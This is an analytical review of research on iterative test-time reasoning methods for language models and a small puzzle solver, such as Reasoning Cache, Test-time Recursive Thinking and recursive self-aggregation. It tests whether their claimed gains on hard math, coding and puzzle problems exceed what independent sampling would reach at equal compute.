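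Two other experiments suggest how many problems a fresh run might have solved. In Xu and colleagues' frozen-model control on AIME, a second run of 128 attempts solved 17.6% of the problems that the first had left unsolved. Qu and colleagues used the same base model as Wu and colleagues and a similar set of problems. In their experiment, 16 fresh attempts solved 7.42% of the problems that the model had already failed 128 times. If solve rates near zero follow a power law, as described earlier, this result gives an exponent b of about 0.65. A fresh run as long as the filter run would then solve 1 − 2^(−0.65), or about 36%, of the problems.

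| Method | Tokens per problem | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, 16 fresh attempts | 0.26 million | 2% to 4% (estimate) |
| Untrained model, 256 fresh attempts | 4.1 million | 18% to 36% (estimate) |
| Untrained model, 16 runs of the loop | 4.1 million | 20% |
| Trained model, 16 runs of the loop | 4.1 million | Nearly 35% |

The estimates are rough because the lower figures come from a different model on different problems, and the higher ones extrapolate from 16 attempts to 256. Both results for the loop still fall within the range that independent attempts might have reached with the same number of tokens. The untrained model's 20% is near the bottom of that range, which gives little reason to think the loop alone solved problems that more sampling would not. The trained model's result is more promising, but a new baseline could still match it.

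The comparison also puts the loop at a disadvantage in one respect, because only the last answer of each run counts. The loop therefore gets 16 chances to be right, while independent attempts get 256. If the model finds the correct answer in the fifth turn and abandons it in the ninth, the run fails. Fewer answers also mean fewer lucky guesses, and someone without an answer key has to choose among only 16 candidates instead of 256.

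The token totals are limits rather than measured usage. Summaries could increase the loop's total by up to 13%. But about half of the model's attempts at HMMT problems finish within 4,000 tokens, so 256 independent attempts may use far fewer than 4.1 million. Wu and colleagues do not state the filter's token limit, but it matters less because the model nearly always stops before 16,000.

### What the controls leave open

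The comparison has a good control for training. Both models use the same loop with the same budget, so the loop alone can't explain the 15-point difference between them. The comparison also has a partial fresh baseline. At a budget of 16,000 tokens, the loop has room for only one turn, so the untrained model's pass@16 comes from 16 ordinary attempts. As the budget grows from there, both models' scores rise and the gap between them widens.

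The gap between the trained and untrained models could widen with more turns even if the summaries did nothing, though Wu and colleagues take it as evidence that training taught the model to make better use of the loop. Suppose every turn is an independent attempt, with a solve rate of 0.1% for the untrained model and 0.2% for the trained one, and neither model ever abandons a correct answer. With one turn per run, pass@16 is 1.6% for the untrained model and 3.2% for the trained one. With 16 turns, it is 23% and 40%. A small rise in the solve rate is therefore enough to produce numbers close to the published ones. Running RCT-4B for 256 independent attempts, without the loop, would show how much of its gain comes from a higher solve rate per attempt.

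The models also used different sampling settings. Wu and colleagues list a temperature of 1 for RCT-4B, with no tokens excluded. The untrained model had a temperature of 0.7 and drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. Excluding the other tokens can make some solutions impossible for it to produce. Part of the 15 points may therefore come from the settings, and running the untrained model at a temperature of 1 would show how much.

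The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of problems, which Wu and colleagues do not state. If there were 50, the untrained model solved about 10 and the trained model about 17. The trained model might then have solved ten that the untrained model missed, and missed three that the untrained model solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 9% of the time. With 150 problems, the same solve rates would be hard to explain by chance. Wu and colleagues' code page links to the trained model and both training sets but not to the hard problems, so others would have to build a new set to repeat the test.

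The one comparison with independent attempts at an equal token budget used IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems. Wu and colleagues compared one run of 256,000 tokens with a majority vote over 16 single-turn answers. The long run was clearly more accurate for both models, which is useful to anyone who needs one answer and has no answer key. But a correct answer that appears once among 16 nearly always loses the vote, so the result doesn't show whether independent attempts would have found the correct answer.

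### Programs solved after ten failures

Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, make a similar claim based on a much shorter filter. Their method also passes notes from one round to the next, but these notes list mistakes to avoid. In each round, the model devises a different strategy for each new solution, writes the solutions and picks the best. It then compares the others with the best one and adds to the list. For programming problems, it also writes its own unit tests and runs the solutions on them, so it needs no answer key.

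Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on 203 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with eight rounds of two programs each. The method eventually solved 36 problems (17.7%) on which ten independent attempts had all failed. They call these breakthroughs and describe them as "unreachable through independent sampling within practical sample budgets".

Ten failures are too few to support that. A model with a solve rate of 0.05 fails ten times in a row 60% of the time. It then has a 56% chance of solving the problem if it independently writes another 16 programs. About a third of all problems with this solve rate would therefore count as breakthroughs even if the method only sampled again.

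A better measure in the same paper is Zhuang and colleagues' comparison of their method with ordinary sampling at equal numbers of programs. Their method raised pass@k by 2 to 7 percentage points across two OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3. On 203 problems, that is a gain of about four to 14 problems, far fewer than 36. The comparison also slightly favors their method, because the program count leaves out eight further model calls per problem for comparing solutions and writing notes.

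Most of the improvement in final accuracy came from choosing better among the programs. For o4-mini, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 73.9%, with 3.0 points coming from the strategies and notes and 7.4 from running the self-written tests. The tests hardly changed the share of problems with a correct program in at least one round, which was 78.3% without them and 78.8% with them.

One of the breakthroughs does show how notes could lead a model to a new approach. The task was to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by flipping digits, with a penalty that depends on how many ones the row contains. For four rounds, the model's programs flipped only the digits that differed, in various orders. The model recorded in its notes that this failed, and that flipping a matching 1 to 0 and back again later can lower the penalty. In the fifth round, it wrote a program based on that idea, and its answers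 were correct from then through the eighth round.

That is a plausible account of how the solution came about, but Zhuang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the method, and an independent attempt might have found the same idea. Sampling 256 programs for each of the 36 problems would take 9,216 attempts, about three times as many as the method's own run over the whole test. Any problem still unsolved after that would be a much stronger case.

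### Runs that get stuck

An answer that builds on an earlier one can inherit its errors, as in the geometry problem. Rance and colleagues measured how often this stops a sequential method from making progress. They tested 27 combinations of three methods (Reasoning Cache without training, Self-Refine and recursive self-aggregation), three models and three tests. The tests were IMO-AnswerBench, AMO-Bench-P (39 harder competition problems) and a set of 100 small reasoning games.

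To find out where a run had stopped exploring, Rance and colleagues had a model summarise each answer in four sentences. A second model turned each summary into a list of numbers, and a program grouped the answers whose numbers were similar. They then looked for attractors, which are small sets of groups that a run tends to enter and then leaves less than 10% of the time at each step. On average, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor within the first four steps. This share ranged from 23.3% for Reasoning Cache with the model GPT OSS 120B on the games to 88.7% for recursive self-aggregation with the same model on IMO-AnswerBench.

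Getting stuck on an answer does no harm if the answer is correct. On a problem about the diagonals of a 1,001-sided polygon, one run of Self-Refine gave the correct answer, 499,000, at the start and kept returning to it. Another run made a different error in each of its first three answers. From the fourth answer on, it repeated the same false claim, that a regular polygon must be the worst case.

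Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping from wrong attractors would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points. Among pairs of runs on the same problem that both ended in attractors, 15.4% had exactly one attractor that held only wrong answers, so at least 7.7% of the attractors were wrong on a problem that another run could solve. Since 74.7% of all runs ended in an attractor, the possible gain is 0.747 × 7.7, or about 5.8 points. But a second run reached a correct answer on all of these problems, so independent attempts, which start from scratch, might recover many of them.

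### Coverage with one model and with several

Rance and colleagues also compared the sequential methods with independent attempts, allowing each 60 answers per problem. The single model is GPT OSS 120B, the strongest of the three. The mixture picks one of the three models at random for every call. Each entry is coverage.

| Method | Model | IMO-AnswerBench | AMO-Bench-P | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
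| Independent attempts | Single | 82.8% | 64.5% | 79.0% |
| Reasoning Cache, untrained | Single | 81.3% | 64.1% | 77.0% |
| Self-Refine | Single | 84.3% | 62.4% | 80.7% |
| Recursive self-aggregation | Single | 80.0% | 66.7% | 79.0% |
| Independent attempts | Mixture | 82.0% | 62.8% | 77.3% |
| Reasoning Cache, untrained | Mixture | 84.3% | 65.0% | 79.3% |
| Self-Refine | Mixture | 86.3% | 65.0% | 77.3% |
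| Recursive self-aggregation | Mixture | 87.2% | 70.1% | 81.3% |

With a single model, the sequential methods beat independent attempts in three of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in five. Reasoning Cache lost on all three tests, though never by more than two points. Reasoning Cache and Self-Refine also used extra tokens for their summaries and critiques.

Mixing the models reduced the share of runs that got stuck within four steps by 21.2 points on average, and coverage was 3.3 points higher than with independent attempts by the same mixture. Compared with independent attempts by the strongest model alone, which is the harder baseline, the average gain was 1.9 points, mostly from recursive self-aggregation. With the other two methods, the mixture gained less than a point on average over that baseline.

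The clearest case of a new solution is a number theory problem from IMO-AnswerBench that none of the three models solved alone with either kind of method. GPT OSS 120B kept answering 17,424, using a derivation whose only error was that it let in some even numbers. Gemma 3 12B, a much weaker model, often answered 132, which was further from the correct answer but came from a different approach. Recursive self-aggregation then gave both solutions to GPT OSS 120B. The conflict between them led it to recheck a part of its derivation that it had always left unchanged. It first produced a third wrong answer, 263, and then reached the correct one, 69,169, in the next aggregation step.

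Rance and colleagues picked this problem by hand, and their coverage figures do not show how many others are like it. But they had already sampled 180 independent answers per problem for their baselines, so they could test the mixture on a zero-success set by counting how many problems it solved among those with no success in the 180 samples.

### How the findings on Reasoning Cache fit together

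Without training, Reasoning Cache solved 20% of the never-solved problems in one paper and did slightly worse than independent attempts in another. The two results are compatible, because 256 fresh attempts might also have solved about 20% of those problems. In that case, the untrained loop did no better than independent sampling in either experiment.

The loop can still improve accuracy without improving coverage. Wu and colleagues ran it on IMO-AnswerBench with untrained gpt-oss models, the same family that Rance and colleagues used, and accuracy rose with more turns. The experiments differ in that Wu and colleagues allowed longer turns and a higher reasoning effort. But a model that checks its summary and corrects mistakes will answer more reliably, including on problems it would have solved anyway in some of 60 attempts. This sharpening raises accuracy much more than coverage.

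The choice of problems also affects whether a gain is visible. On IMO-AnswerBench, 60 independent attempts by GPT OSS 120B left only about 69 of 400 problems unsolved. A method that solved a fifth of those would add at most 3.4 points to the overall score, and losses on other problems could cancel the gain. On a set of only the unsolved problems, the same method would score 20%, and no losses could offset the gain because the model had no earlier successes to lose.

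Neither study settles what training adds. Rance and colleagues did not train any model, and the trained model, RCT-4B, scored higher on the never-solved problems. RCT-4B was trained to reason from its own summaries, including unhelpful ones, so it may be better at abandoning a wrong idea. Comparing how often RCT-4B and its base model get stuck would test this directly.

The loop may also help less when the base model is poor at following instructions. Wu and colleagues found smaller relative gains with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a version of the model specialised for reasoning. It sometimes ignored the summary, and its own summaries left out important details.

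### A solver that always fails in the same way

*Resample the Answer* (Illouz, 2026) studied the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of a few million parameters that fills in grid puzzles such as sudoku and writes no text. The model keeps two internal states, one that it decodes into the finished grid and one that serves as working memory, and it updates both over 16 steps. Nothing in the process is random, so if the model fails a puzzle once, it will fail the same way every time, and its solve rate on that puzzle is zero. With a language model, there is always some doubt about whether further attempts would have solved the problem.

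Running a failed attempt for more steps can still solve the puzzle. Illouz let failed runs continue for up to 16 more blocks of 16 steps each. The model had failed 141 of 1,000 very hard sudokus, and continuing solved 73.8% of those. Most of these failures therefore happened because the solver ran out of steps, much as a language model can hit a token limit. The model had also failed 96 of 308 puzzles in a second set, which mixes five kinds of puzzle, and continuing solved only 15.6% of those.

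The extra steps extended what the solver could do, since repeating the run exactly would have solved none of these puzzles. But exact repetition is a poor baseline. Illouz also restarted the solver with one of its two states randomized, which allows independent attempts. The table shows the share of failed puzzles each approach solved after 16 and 64 extra blocks.

| Extra compute | Sudoku, 16 blocks | Sudoku, 64 blocks | Mixed puzzles, 16 blocks | Mixed puzzles, 64 blocks |
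|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the failed run | 74% | 82% | 16% | 20% |
| Restart with random working memory | 79% | 85% | 21% | 27% |
| Restart with a random answer state | 88% | 96% | 40% | 54% |

Independent restarts did better than continuing in every column, and much better when the randomness was in the answer state. Illouz chose that kind of restart partly by looking at results on these same puzzles, so the figures may slightly overstate its advantage, but the differences are large.

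The old answer also seems to keep a failed run from recovering. When Illouz continued failed runs but replaced the answer state with random values before each block, 16 blocks rescued 89% of the sudokus and 34% of the mixed puzzles. Replacing the working memory instead rescued 74% and 19%, hardly better than leaving both states alone. The solver recomputes its working memory from the puzzle and the current answer, so a wrong answer soon restores the reasoning that goes with it.

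A language model that reads its own summary is a very different system, but the geometry problem suggests that it can fail in a similar way. Researchers could test this by deleting only the proposed answer from each summary. They would also need to give the independent attempts enough randomness, because the puzzle results show that longer computation can easily look necessary when those attempts are too similar.
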